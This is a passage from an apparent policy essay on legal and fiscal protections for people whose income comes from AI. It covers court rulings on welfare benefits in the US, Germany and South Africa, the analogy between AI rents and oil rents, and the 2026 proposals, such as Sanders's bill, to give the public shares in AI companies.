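The U.S. Supreme Court soon narrowed *Goldberg*. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials decided from medical reports that he could work again. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court ruled that he had no right to a hearing before the payments stopped. It weighed how much the recipient stood to lose, how likely a hearing was to prevent mistakes, and how much a hearing would cost the government. The Court reasoned that disabled workers might have savings or qualify for other help, and that doctors can put their findings in writing.

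The evidence on both points was mixed. Half of disabled workers' families had less than $940 in cash and other liquid savings. Estimates of how often officials reversed their decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on the cases counted. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure after his benefits stopped and ended up sleeping in one bed.

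*Goldberg* also protects only recipients who have an entitlement, which Congress can remove. Congress replaced family aid with TANF in 1996 and stated in the U.S. Code's *§ 601. Purpose* that the new programme does not entitle any individual or family to assistance. A Colorado appeals court still required proper notice in 2001, because the state's own rules specified whom officials should pay. People living only on AI income would have as strong a claim as the New Yorkers did to a hearing before their payments stopped, but only if the law required officials to pay them.

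### Germany's minimum

Germany's constitution contains no explicit right to an income, but the Federal Constitutional Court derived one in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* from the articles that protect human dignity and make Germany a social state. The right covers what people need to survive and to take some part in social, cultural and political life. The constitution forbids amendments that affect the principles in these articles, so even a large majority in parliament could not simply abolish the right.

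The judges left the amount to parliament but required it to calculate needs openly, using reliable figures and plausible methods. Parliament had set children's benefits at a percentage of the adult rate without studying what children need, and had deducted some items from the adult rate without good evidence. It had until the end of 2010 to replace the old rates, which stayed in force in the meantime. The new rate for a single adult was €364 a month, only €5 more than before. In 2014 the court accepted the new method, holding that judges should intervene only against clear defects, according to ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010*.

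The court went further for asylum seekers in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012*. It called their cash benefits "evidently insufficient" because parliament had not changed them since 1993, and ordered higher payments until parliament passed a new law. It treated the minimum as a human right, so the government owed it to people who were not German and could not vote.

A minimum is of limited use if officials can cut it as a penalty. In 2018 German job centres imposed 904,000 sanctions, according to Diakonie Württemberg (2019), a church charity. A person who broke certain rules about looking for work lost 30% of the basic rate for three months. A second breach within a year raised the cut to 60%, and a third stopped all payments, including those for rent and health insurance contributions. At the 2019 rate of €424 a month for a single adult, the first penalty would have left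 €297 and the second €170.

The court ruled on these penalties in November 2019. *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019) explains that the state may require people to help themselves, but a sanction must actually serve that purpose. The court allowed the 30% cut, provided that officials could waive it in cases of extreme hardship and end it early once the person cooperated. It rejected the larger penalties because the government had no convincing evidence that they worked, although the rules had existed for years.

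Schmid (2019), in *Hartz IV-Sanktionen*, criticised the judgment for allowing any cut to what was supposed to be an absolute minimum. The objection is hard to answer, because a person whose benefit is cut by 30% for missing a training course still needs as much food as before. The judges also allowed the state to stop all payments to someone who refuses, without good reason, a suitable job that is actually available and would support them, because that person could meet their own needs.

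German governments have since tried to use that exception. A 2024 law let job centres withhold the whole basic rate for up to two months from people who persistently refused work. In October 2025 a new coalition announced a stricter plan. People who missed two appointments would lose 30%, those who missed a third would lose the whole basic rate, and those who still did not get in touch would lose their rent payments too. Parliament passed a reform on 5 March 2026, and nearly all of it took effect on 1 July, according to the labour ministry's *FAQ zur Umgestaltung der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (BMAS, 2026).

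A total cut for missed appointments is harder to justify under the 2019 judgment than one for refusing a job, because attending an appointment does not pay for food. Supporters of the plan can reply that anyone able to visit the job centre can get the money back, and that the 2019 case did not concern missed appointments. But some people may miss appointments because they are ill. Dzienus, Rietenberg and colleagues (2026), of the Greens, cited the constitutional minimum against the government's approach in *Chancen statt Stigmatisierung*. The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on the new sanctions yet.

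The government may gain little from them. In *Neue Grundsicherung*, Schupp expected small savings at best, because many of the roughly 5.4 million recipients face serious obstacles to finding work.

If AI left few jobs to refuse, the court's 2019 reasoning would give recipients more protection. A sanction could hardly help someone into work that did not exist, and the exception for refusing a real job would seldom apply. A government could impose other duties, such as volunteering, but it would have to explain how they helped people support themselves.

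### South Africa's reasonableness test

South Africa's 1996 constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right of access to social assistance. The state must take "reasonable" measures to fulfil this right over time, within its available resources.

The Constitutional Court explained what this means in *Government of the Republic of South Africa v. Grootboom* (2000), a case about the similar right to housing. Irene Grootboom was one of about 900 people living on a sports field near Cape Town after the authorities evicted them from private land. Their supporters asked the court to define a minimum that the state owed everyone. The judges declined, partly because they lacked the information to do so, and asked instead whether the government's housing programme was reasonable. They found it unreasonable because it offered nothing to people in desperate need. The ruling did not give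 individuals a right to a house on demand. Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

*Khosa v. Minister of Social Development* (2004) had a more direct effect. Louis Khosa and other Mozambicans who had settled in South Africa were poor enough to receive grants, but only citizens qualified. The court held that excluding permanent residents was unreasonable and discriminatory. The government objected to the cost, which the court estimated would add less than 2% to spending on grants. The judges read the words "or permanent residents" into the law instead of sending it back to parliament. They could do this because the amount of the grant was already fixed, so they only had to decide who received it. The ruling did not cover temporary residents, and two judges dissented.

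### Who keeps the money moving

By 2017 South Africa's government was relying on a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, to pay about 17 million social grants. The Constitutional Court had declared the company's contract invalid because it had been awarded through a flawed process, but suspended that declaration so that payments could continue. The state's social security agency promised to take over the work by April 2017 but did not prepare in time. Weeks before the contract ended, only the company could pay the grants.

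The Black Sash, a human rights organisation, went to court, and on 17 March the Constitutional Court ordered the agency and the company to keep paying grants for another 12 months on the same terms. In *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017), it held that both had a constitutional duty to do so. Bizcommunity's *PPP parties should learn from current SASSA/CPS saga* explains that under South African law, a private company that performs a public function such as paying grants counts as an organ of state for that purpose. An AI company that distributed a public income under contract could have a similar duty, but one that made its own voluntary payments might not.

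The court also ordered the company to protect recipients' personal data, which businesses had used to sell them loans and other products. It appointed experts to supervise the agency, and a later order, published by Politicsweb, required monthly reports. The judges eventually made the minister, Bathabile Dlamini, pay a fifth of the legal costs herself. In 2022 a criminal court convicted her of lying under oath to an inquiry into her role.

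The grants continued, but the court had to extend a contract it had already found unlawful. It could order the company to pay people because the company had the machines and staff to do so and parliament had provided the money.

In November 2025, a government shutdown interrupted food stamps for 42 million Americans. Congress had not passed a budget, and the Trump administration said it lacked the money to pay full benefits. A federal judge in Rhode Island, John McConnell, ordered it to pay in full by 7 November, partly with $4 billion set aside for other purposes. Late that evening the Supreme Court put the order on hold, where it stayed until Congress ended the shutdown and restored the benefits, as Howe recounts in *Trump administration withdraws request for Supreme Court to pause district court ruling*. The parties later agreed to dismiss the case.

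A delay of a week or two matters a great deal to someone who buys food with each payment. The Canadian courts took even longer, first ruling on the account freezes nearly two years after the freezes ended.

### Constitutional rights and social spending

These rulings come from countries with unusually active courts. In *Rights without Resources*, Chilton and Versteeg (2017) combined data on constitutional rights in 196 countries with World Bank figures on public spending. They used several statistical methods to test whether governments that adopted rights to education or health care spent more on them. They report that by 2012, 81% of constitutions included a right to education and 71% protected access to health care.

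They found no statistically significant increase in spending, and none large enough to matter in practice. *Constitutional law meets comparative politics* similarly reports no correlation between how strongly courts protect social rights and how much welfare countries provide. This is good evidence that writing a right into a constitution does not usually make a government more generous.

Chilton and Versteeg's study is weaker evidence about security of income. It did not cover cash benefits, and its average includes countries whose courts rarely rule against the government. Much of what courts have achieved would also be invisible in total spending. The Black Sash ruling kept grants going without raising them, even *Khosa* would hardly show up in national accounts, and a hearing that saves one family's benefit would not show up at all.

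### Objections to relying on judges

Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the judiciary has "no influence over either the sword or the purse". Critics of social rights make the same point about budgets. Judges see one group of claimants at a time and cannot easily tell which other services will lose money if that group wins. The Trump administration argued that Judge McConnell was taking food stamp money from a fund for school meals. The plaintiffs answered that nearly $20 billion would remain in that fund, so the judge could at least test the claim against the government's own figures. The South African judges did much the same in *Khosa*.

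Judges also cannot force a government to obey. Kuwait's government has put decisions on citizenship beyond the courts' reach, and Venezuela's supreme court annulled an election the opposition seemed to have won. Courts work best where a government that ignored them would lose votes, investment or the cooperation of its own officials. This protection might weaken if AI reduced the government's need for all three, as Kulveit and Amodei fear. Judges do have some tools of their own. In South Africa, for example, they can supervise how the government carries out a ruling and order officials to pay legal costs personally.

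The democratic objection to judges protecting benefits is that voters can remove legislators who set benefits badly, but not judges. Alaska's supreme court left the dividend to elected politicians for a related reason. The objection is weak against *Goldberg*, because a hearing mainly makes officials apply the legislature's rules correctly. It is also weak when the people who lose benefits cannot vote, as with Nestor, the Mozambicans in South Africa and asylum seekers in Germany. It is strongest when judges set the amount of a benefit for the whole population. The German and South African courts have largely avoided doing that.

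Courts have therefore protected procedure best, because a judge can check whether officials followed the law without deciding how rich a country is or what its people need. Courts can also keep payments going when the money is available and the problem is a missing contract or a failed administrator, but they have struggled when the legislature has not provided the money. They have been weakest at protecting the level of payments, where even Germany's court has mostly asked parliament to justify its figures.

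People living on AI income could use these protections against an official who cut them off for speaking out, but would be much less protected if a legislature slowly reduced everyone's payment.

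## How AI rents differ from oil rents

Like oil, AI can bring in a lot of money with very few workers. However, AI differs from oil in two ways that are bad for citizens. It could replace people in the rest of the economy, which oil never did, and its owners can move their profits abroad. But the leading AI countries already have broad taxes, which helps citizens. It is also unclear whether AI companies will earn lasting rents, because rivals can copy their models.

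| Feature | Oil | AI | Does the difference help citizens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Few per dollar of revenue | Few per dollar of revenue | No difference |
| Taxpayers | A few companies | A few companies | No difference |
| Ownership | Mostly states | Mostly private companies | Could help or hurt |
| Location | Fixed | Data centres stay put, but profits can move | Hurts |
| Copying | Impossible | Rivals catch up within months | Helps buyers, but leaves less to tax |
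| Other people's jobs | Mostly safe | At risk across the economy | Hurts |
| Soldiers and officials | Rulers need them | Rulers may need fewer | Hurts |
| Taxes and elections | Often weak before oil | Broad taxes and, in some countries, old democracies | Helps |

### Workers, owners and soldiers

Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, took in about $440 billion in 2024 with some 75,000 employees, or nearly $6 million per employee. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, took in about $3.6 million per employee in its 2025 financial year, while the supermarket chain Walmart took in about $320,000. Only a small number of people could interrupt oil or AI revenue by going on strike. The companies would have much more leverage. If five of them paid half of a country's taxes in equal shares, a dispute with one could threaten a tenth of its tax revenue.

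Since the 1970s most oil-rich governments have owned their oil or taken most of the profits, whereas the leading American AI companies are private. Private ownership may protect citizens, because the government has to pass a tax law to get the money, and a rich company can afford to challenge the government in court. But a rich company can also buy influence, and Carvalho expects AI companies to do so through lobbying, political donations and the media.

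An oil company cannot move an oil field to avoid a tax. Data centres are hard to move too, but an AI company can transfer ownership of its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record its profits there. Digital companies already do this (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026, *Position*). Governments may have to offer AI companies good terms to keep them, which would leave less money for everyone else.

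AI could make teachers, drivers and builders less useful, which oil did not do. A government might then lose wage taxes just as its AI revenue grew. Rulers with oil money still had to hire soldiers, police and officials. If AI could do those jobs, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people than any oil monarch does. No oil state has been in this position, so anyone judging by the history of oil states may underestimate the danger.

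Many oil states were poor autocracies with few taxes when they began earning oil money. The United States, which leads in AI, had competitive elections and a broad income tax long before AI, much as Norway was a democracy before it found oil. There is little evidence that oil destroys established democracies, so Americans have good reason to be less worried. This reasoning does not apply to China, the second AI power, which has broad taxes but no competitive national elections.

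### Objections to the comparison

Some critics think the comparison with oil explains very little, because countries such as Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for their histories to show what oil does by itself. This criticism is fair for the popular version of the argument, but less fair for studies that follow the same countries over time.

Most Saudi citizens live fairly comfortably but cannot vote their government out. People living on AI income might face a situation closer to this than to poverty. Irwin and colleagues, writing about AI, wrongly name Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty".

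Other critics accept that people would lose economic leverage but think the effects would come too slowly to matter. They expect AI propaganda, or a coup carried out with AI, to end a democracy long before falling tax revenue would. But the dangers are connected, since a coup is easier when fewer soldiers, officials and workers have to cooperate.

### How much governments still depend on work

Most rich countries still pay for government largely by taxing work. In fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes, which fall mainly on wages, supplied about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes another third, and corporate income tax about a tenth.

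Workers' share of national income in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026).

The American labour share began falling decades ago, so today's AI cannot explain the decline. In eleven other rich countries, the share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls, since 50% of 150 is more than 60% of 100. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages from 1954 to 2019. However, they assume competitive markets. They expect wages to fall if companies increase their share through market power, which would be one source of AI rents.

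Labour's share could shrink a good deal more before taxes on work stopped being a major source of revenue. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government could raise from such taxes:

Maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = L ÷ (1 + e × L)

The most a government can raise by taxing earnings depends on labour's share of income (L) and on how strongly taxable earnings shrink when taxes rise (e). If e is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when labour's share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and about 10% when it is 10%. For comparison, all American taxes come to about a quarter of GDP. But reaching these maximums would take tax rates of 77% to 95%, so a government would look for other revenue much sooner.

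### Whether AI companies will earn lasting rents

Nobody can copy an oil field, but rivals can train a similar AI model. Some release theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of these have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, which developers do not release for download. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

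The real gap may be larger. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for.

A company whose model is a few months ahead can charge high prices to customers who need the best model, but it has to keep spending to stay ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will do more of the repetitive work, while closed developers may keep an advantage by training on feedback from their users.

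The companies that develop AI models have had little rent to share so far. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly spends well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue. These losses do not rule out future rents, because the companies are spending heavily on future models. According to Wossnig, the leading developers do not expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030, with Anthropic aiming for slightly earlier.

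Much of the money from AI goes to the companies that supply computing power. Nvidia kept more than half of its revenue as profit in its 2025 financial year. Such high profits may not last. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), a theoretical paper written with extensive help from AI, argues that computing power earns a lasting rent only if it stays scarce.

Carvalho suggests that AI profits might end up with companies that build services on AI models. During the internet boom of the 1990s, investors expected Cisco, which sold network equipment, to become hugely profitable, but Google, Facebook and Amazon gained most. A government that planned to fund incomes by taxing only model developers might therefore tax the wrong companies.

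### Why fewer companies could make a basic income easier to fund

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asked how productive AI would have to become before its profits could pay for a basic income, even if it created no new jobs. The income is $12,000 a year for every American adult, or about 11% of GDP. The government can afford it when:

Basic income ÷ GDP = public share × (1 − cost share) × AI capital's income ÷ GDP

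The public share is what the government takes through taxes or ownership, and the cost share is what is spent on running the AI. Nayebi sets the public share at 14.5%, about what American companies pay in federal tax, and the cost share at 60%. With these values, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks machines can do. Raising the public share to a third would reduce this to about three times.

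The first result is impossible, because the government receives only 5.8% of AI capital's income with those settings, and that income would have to be about 190% of GDP to pay for the scheme. Even with no running costs, it would have to be 76% of GDP. The calculation therefore suggests that today's corporate tax rates could not fund this basic income, however capable AI became. With a public share of a third, the required income is 83% of GDP, which is possible in principle but would leave little for anyone else.

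Nayebi also found that a basic income is easier to fund when fewer companies control AI, because their larger profits give the government more to tax. In the main version of the model, five equal companies make extra profits worth a fifth of GDP, and ten make a tenth. These amounts are not realistic, since a single company's extra profit would equal the whole of GDP. But the pattern is plausible, because competition passes gains to customers through lower prices, and a tax on profits does not capture those gains. A sales tax could recover some of the money, but the people the basic income is meant to support would pay part of it.

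A government that relied on monopoly profits to pay its citizens would have a reason to protect the monopoly. Norway's parliament suspended its oil fund's ethical guidelines over a much smaller financial risk than losing those profits would be.

### Carvalho's AI oligarchy

Carvalho wants governments to limit the power of AI companies because, in the worst case, the companies and the state could merge into an oligarchy. To win its rivalry with China, the American government would exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them and favour a few. With this backing, the companies could raise money cheaply and buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and businesses that use AI. They could also raise their prices once a customer has replaced its staff with AI and cannot easily go back.

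As wage taxes shrink, the government has to negotiate with AI companies over tax, which gives the companies a say in what it funds. The companies could punish a critic by refusing access to their AI or by secretly supplying a worse version, which the critic would struggle to prove.

In the end, the owners no longer need other people. Carvalho compares them with feudal lords, who could be brutal but depended on peasants to grow their food and owed them protection in return. Owners with enough robots would have no such ties. They could let public schools and health care decay, and live apart from everyone else.

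The deal over tax is the most believable part, because any government with only a few large taxpayers has to bargain with them. A lasting alliance between owners and politicians is less believable, because AI companies compete with one another and politicians in a democracy need votes. Carvalho accepts that cheap open models would weaken the companies' power. But these models would not make employers need workers again, so democracy could still be at risk without a monopoly.

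### Countries without their own AI companies

A country that buys its AI from abroad is more like an oil importer than an oil state, because it pays the rent instead of collecting it. Unlike an oil importer, it could lose many of its jobs to the product it buys.

Wossnig simulated an economy, using Britain as the example, in which a foreign company supplies the AI and charges British businesses a licence fee. They deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so corporate tax collects almost nothing. The rent is a quarter of the value produced by AI and the people who do mental work, or about an eighth of national output. It would rise to about a quarter of output if the company could charge more as AI became essential, and would approach half if AI also took over a growing share of the economy.

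The foreign owner uses this money to buy British assets. Unless Britain taxes the rent, the owner ends up with 69% of the country's capital if the rent is an eighth of output, and almost all of it if the rent is nearly half.

| Policy | Revenue (% of output) | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the rent | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue in Britain | 3.7 | 51% |
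| 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The levy and the tax on licence fees raise the same amount wherever the company puts its servers. The company can still avoid some tax by booking its British income in another country. In a version with several taxes, an owner that was better at shifting income this way reduced the government's revenue from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. The 30% tax on licence fees is also higher than tax treaties usually allow.

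Wossnig chose the size of the rent for illustration, so the comparison between taxes is more useful than the exact figures. The ownership results also depend on the company reinvesting all of the rent in Britain. If it instead took the rent home as goods, it would end up owning none of Britain's capital, but the British economy would be 25 to 30% smaller.

When the owners of AI companies live in the same country, as in the United States, the government can tax AI rents through ordinary taxes on wealth and dividends. Britain could not do this because the owners live elsewhere. As a share of the economy, the levy on AI revenue would raise only about a third of what Nayebi's basic income would cost.

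Irwin and colleagues propose a tax that governments would collect wherever people use AI. If a user paid $1 for an AI service, a 10% tax would give the user's country 10 cents, even if the model ran on servers elsewhere. Poor countries without data centres could therefore collect it too. The tax would be harder to collect from people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The United States might also retaliate, since existing taxes on digital services have angered it.

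A country could promote open-weight models instead. In Wossnig's simulation, full competition removes almost all of the foreign ownership, but it also removes the rent that the government could have taxed. People would get cheaper AI, but those without wages would still need an income.

Voters in these countries could remove their own government, but not the foreign company or the government that regulates it. Carvalho warns that American AI companies could stop serving another country, much as workers go on strike. If that country had already replaced most of its workers with AI, it could not easily manage without the service.

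## The 2026 proposals for public shares in AI companies

In 2026 American politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to give the public a share of AI profits. None appears to have taken effect by December. The most detailed, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, would put half the stock of every large AI company into a public fund. The bill would give nobody a legal right to a payment, and a recent Supreme Court ruling would probably let a president dismiss the people who ran the fund.

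### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment such as chips, large AI models or advanced robotics. Because the tax covers both chipmakers and model developers, the fund would profit whichever of them ended up with most of the rent. Companies that only build services on other firms' models might not be taxed.

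Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, so someone who owned 10% would then own 5%. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later issued shares to investors or employees would have to give the government an equal number. A company such as Google, which also sells advertising, would first have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days.

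Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because companies made it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. People who had never worked could use the same argument to defend receiving a payment.

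### Who would run the fund

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the seven commissioners for five-year terms, and the Senate would confirm them. The president would have to choose four of the nominees, including the chair, from lists provided by the Senate majority leader, and the other three from lists provided by the House speaker.

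No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but minority leaders would have no lists of their own. For five of the seats, the majority leader or speaker would only have to consult a committee's senior minority member. A party that held the presidency and both chambers could therefore fill four seats with its own members and the rest with sympathetic independents. The bill does not stagger the terms, so all seven terms could end at about the same time.

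Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the same wording, as the ABA Journal reported. On 29 June, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that presidents may now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

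Courts would probably treat the AI commission the same way, since it would exercise government power over large companies. If the president dismissed a commissioner, the replacement would still have to come from a congressional list and win the Senate's approval. But the remaining commissioners would know that the president could dismiss them too.

The Court upheld the independence of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, on the same day. Norway and Timor-Leste use their central banks to manage their oil funds, so an American fund might be safer at the Federal Reserve. However, the Court might not extend the Federal Reserve's special protection to decisions about how AI companies should behave.

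### What people would receive

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent a year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. To pay everyone $1,000 a month at the same rate, the fund would need about $82 trillion.

The bill does not guarantee even the $1,030. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on things such as health care, education and housing. Congress would decide how to divide the money, and could spend none of it. The bill does not set the size of each person's payment or require equal payments, so a recipient would have no particular sum to sue for. Congress could make the payments automatic, as it has for Social Security pensions, which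 do not need a yearly vote.

The source of the cash is also unclear. Under the bill, payouts may not require the fund to sell its shares, so unless the commission chose to sell some, the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Fast-growing technology companies often pay small dividends or none. Dividends of 1% of the fund's value would provide $70 billion, or about $206 per person. The commission could vote for larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

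If the companies lost a quarter of their value, a payout of 5% of the fund's current value would fall from $1,030 to about $770. A payout based on a five-year average would fall only to about $980 in the first year, and would take five years to reach $770 if prices did not recover. The bill uses the average of month-end values over a single year, so the payout would fall by the full amount within about a year. A longer average would give people more time to adjust, but it would deplete the fund faster in a slump, since the $980 payout would be 6.3% of the fund's reduced value.

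Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fund that owned half of each company would bear half the loss, and people who relied on the payments would receive less.

Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to a committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and it does not seem to have moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

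### Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic

President Trump told reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The government had already acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 by converting grants into shares. But *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in AI companies. Trump had called for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, though DeHaven points out that a president cannot create one by executive order.

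In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware put the value of that stake at about $42.6 billion in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

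A fund holding only OpenAI's stake could pay each American about $6 a year at a 5% payout. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% of its shares, the annual payment would be about $100. The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win the administration's favour.

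The shares might instead go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Individuals would then own the shares. Anthropic has supported capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Officials would have to decide which jobs are exposed, giving them discretion they would not have if everyone received an equal share.

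In a January 2026 essay, Amodei favoured progressive taxation, either of everyone or of AI companies in particular. The revenue could fund a basic income. Existing shareholders would keep control of the companies, and Congress would set the tax and the payments.

| Proposal | Who would control the shares | Who would decide the payments | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A federal commission | Congress, every year | Apparently still in committee |
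| Trump's public stakes | Undecided | Undecided | Apparently no formal plan |
| OpenAI's 5% offer | A public fund or individuals | Undecided | Apparently no agreement |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Probably the account holders | Companies, through dividends | A policy paper |
| Amodei's taxes | Existing shareholders | Congress | A suggestion in an essay |

### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control over capital they give citizens. Philanthropy ranks lowest, because the owners choose whether to give. A basic income gives citizens a little more control, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate the companies in their country.

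A sovereign wealth fund ranks higher because the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if the company moves or records its profits in a low-tax country. Universal basic capital, which gives each citizen income-earning assets of their own, ranks higher still because citizens could vote their shares and receive dividends without going through the state. Citizens who can physically switch off machines they own rank highest.

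By this ranking, Sanders's fund would give citizens more control than a basic income funded by Amodei's proposed taxes, and Anthropic's accounts would give them more than either. But Trammell and Ho acknowledge that control is not a single quantity. A democratic fund that used its votes forcefully might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders acting separately.

They also write that public funds give more control to "the citizenry, or at least the state". That qualification matters to people worried about depending on the state, because Sanders's fund would increase the government's power over AI companies but would increase citizens' power only if they could control the government. Control over capital also does not guarantee a steady income. A pensioner with a legal claim to a fixed sum controls no capital, but may be more secure than someone who owns shares in a risky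 company.

### Owning and regulating the same companies

DeHaven argues that a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. Six days before OpenAI's offer became public, the company had delayed the full launch of a model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. If the government had owned shares in OpenAI, it would have had a financial interest in whether the launch went ahead.

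If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and a payment of 5% of the fund's value would fall by about $100 per person. Norway's parliament suspended its fund's ethical guidelines over a smaller risk.

The government already has an interest in these companies' profits because it taxes them at 21%, as defenders of public ownership can point out. But share prices can fall within hours of an announcement, and people may notice a smaller payment more than a fall in tax revenue.

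Sanders thinks public ownership would make the companies safer, not protect them from regulation. His bill would require a commission to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors the commission appointed could pursue these goals even if this reduced profit, and nobody could sue them for it. This might work well under commissioners who cared about safety, but the bill does not rank the five goals, so other commissioners could put solvency first whenever a safety measure threatened the payments.

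Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with such large stakes would have reasons never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue them. But Congress could still use other money, and voters who lived on the payments might demand a rescue.

The fund would also own half of each of the competing AI companies, so it would earn more if they all raised their prices. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies, but the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when the government's directors all had the same goals.

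The fund could reduce the conflict by exchanging many of its AI shares for investments in other industries. A new safety rule would then cost the fund less, but the public would also gain less if AI companies outgrew the rest of the economy.

Another would be to make it harder for the government to hide a risk. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, proposes that government scientists and accredited private testers measure how dangerous AI models are, while elected politicians decide how to respond. Freedman was writing about regulation after *Slaughter*, not about public ownership, but a government that wanted to protect its shares would find it harder to ignore a danger if outside testers had published the evidence.

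### Using the shares against critics

A president who controlled Sanders's commission could press AI companies to refuse service to an opposition newspaper, or to hand over what critics had typed into a chatbot. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority. It could usually win votes too, because the other shareholders would rarely all oppose it. Founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes, since the government would receive half of those too.

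The commission would have to publish its votes every three months, but this would not reveal a private request to an executive. The bill also protects the government's directors from lawsuits claiming they put its goals ahead of profit. One of those goals is public safety, which a government might stretch to cover action against its critics.

Courts would offer some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their views. A newspaper that lost access to an AI model could rely on that ruling, but it would have to show that officials had coerced the company into cutting it off.

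A government can also pressure AI companies without owning shares. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for most of the month. But export controls are hard to hide, while a government that owns shares can apply pressure through a director in a private meeting.

The simplest safeguard would be to give the fund non-voting shares. The government accepted a similar limit at Intel, where it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. But non-voting shares would defeat much of Sanders's purpose, which is to let the public slow AI down. If citizens instead elected the fund's commissioners directly, a president could not choose who ran it, though a party that won most of the seats could still misuse the shares.

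### Would people keep their own shares?

If the government gave the shares to individuals, no official would need to vote them. Dividing $7 trillion equally would give each American about $20,600 in stock. But many people might sell their shares for a one-time payment and give up any future income from them. Trammell and Ho suggest that people could save too little because they are used to supporting themselves by working, and trust the state to look after them if they can't.

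Russia's experience supports this worry. In the early 1990s the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and well-connected investors built up large holdings.

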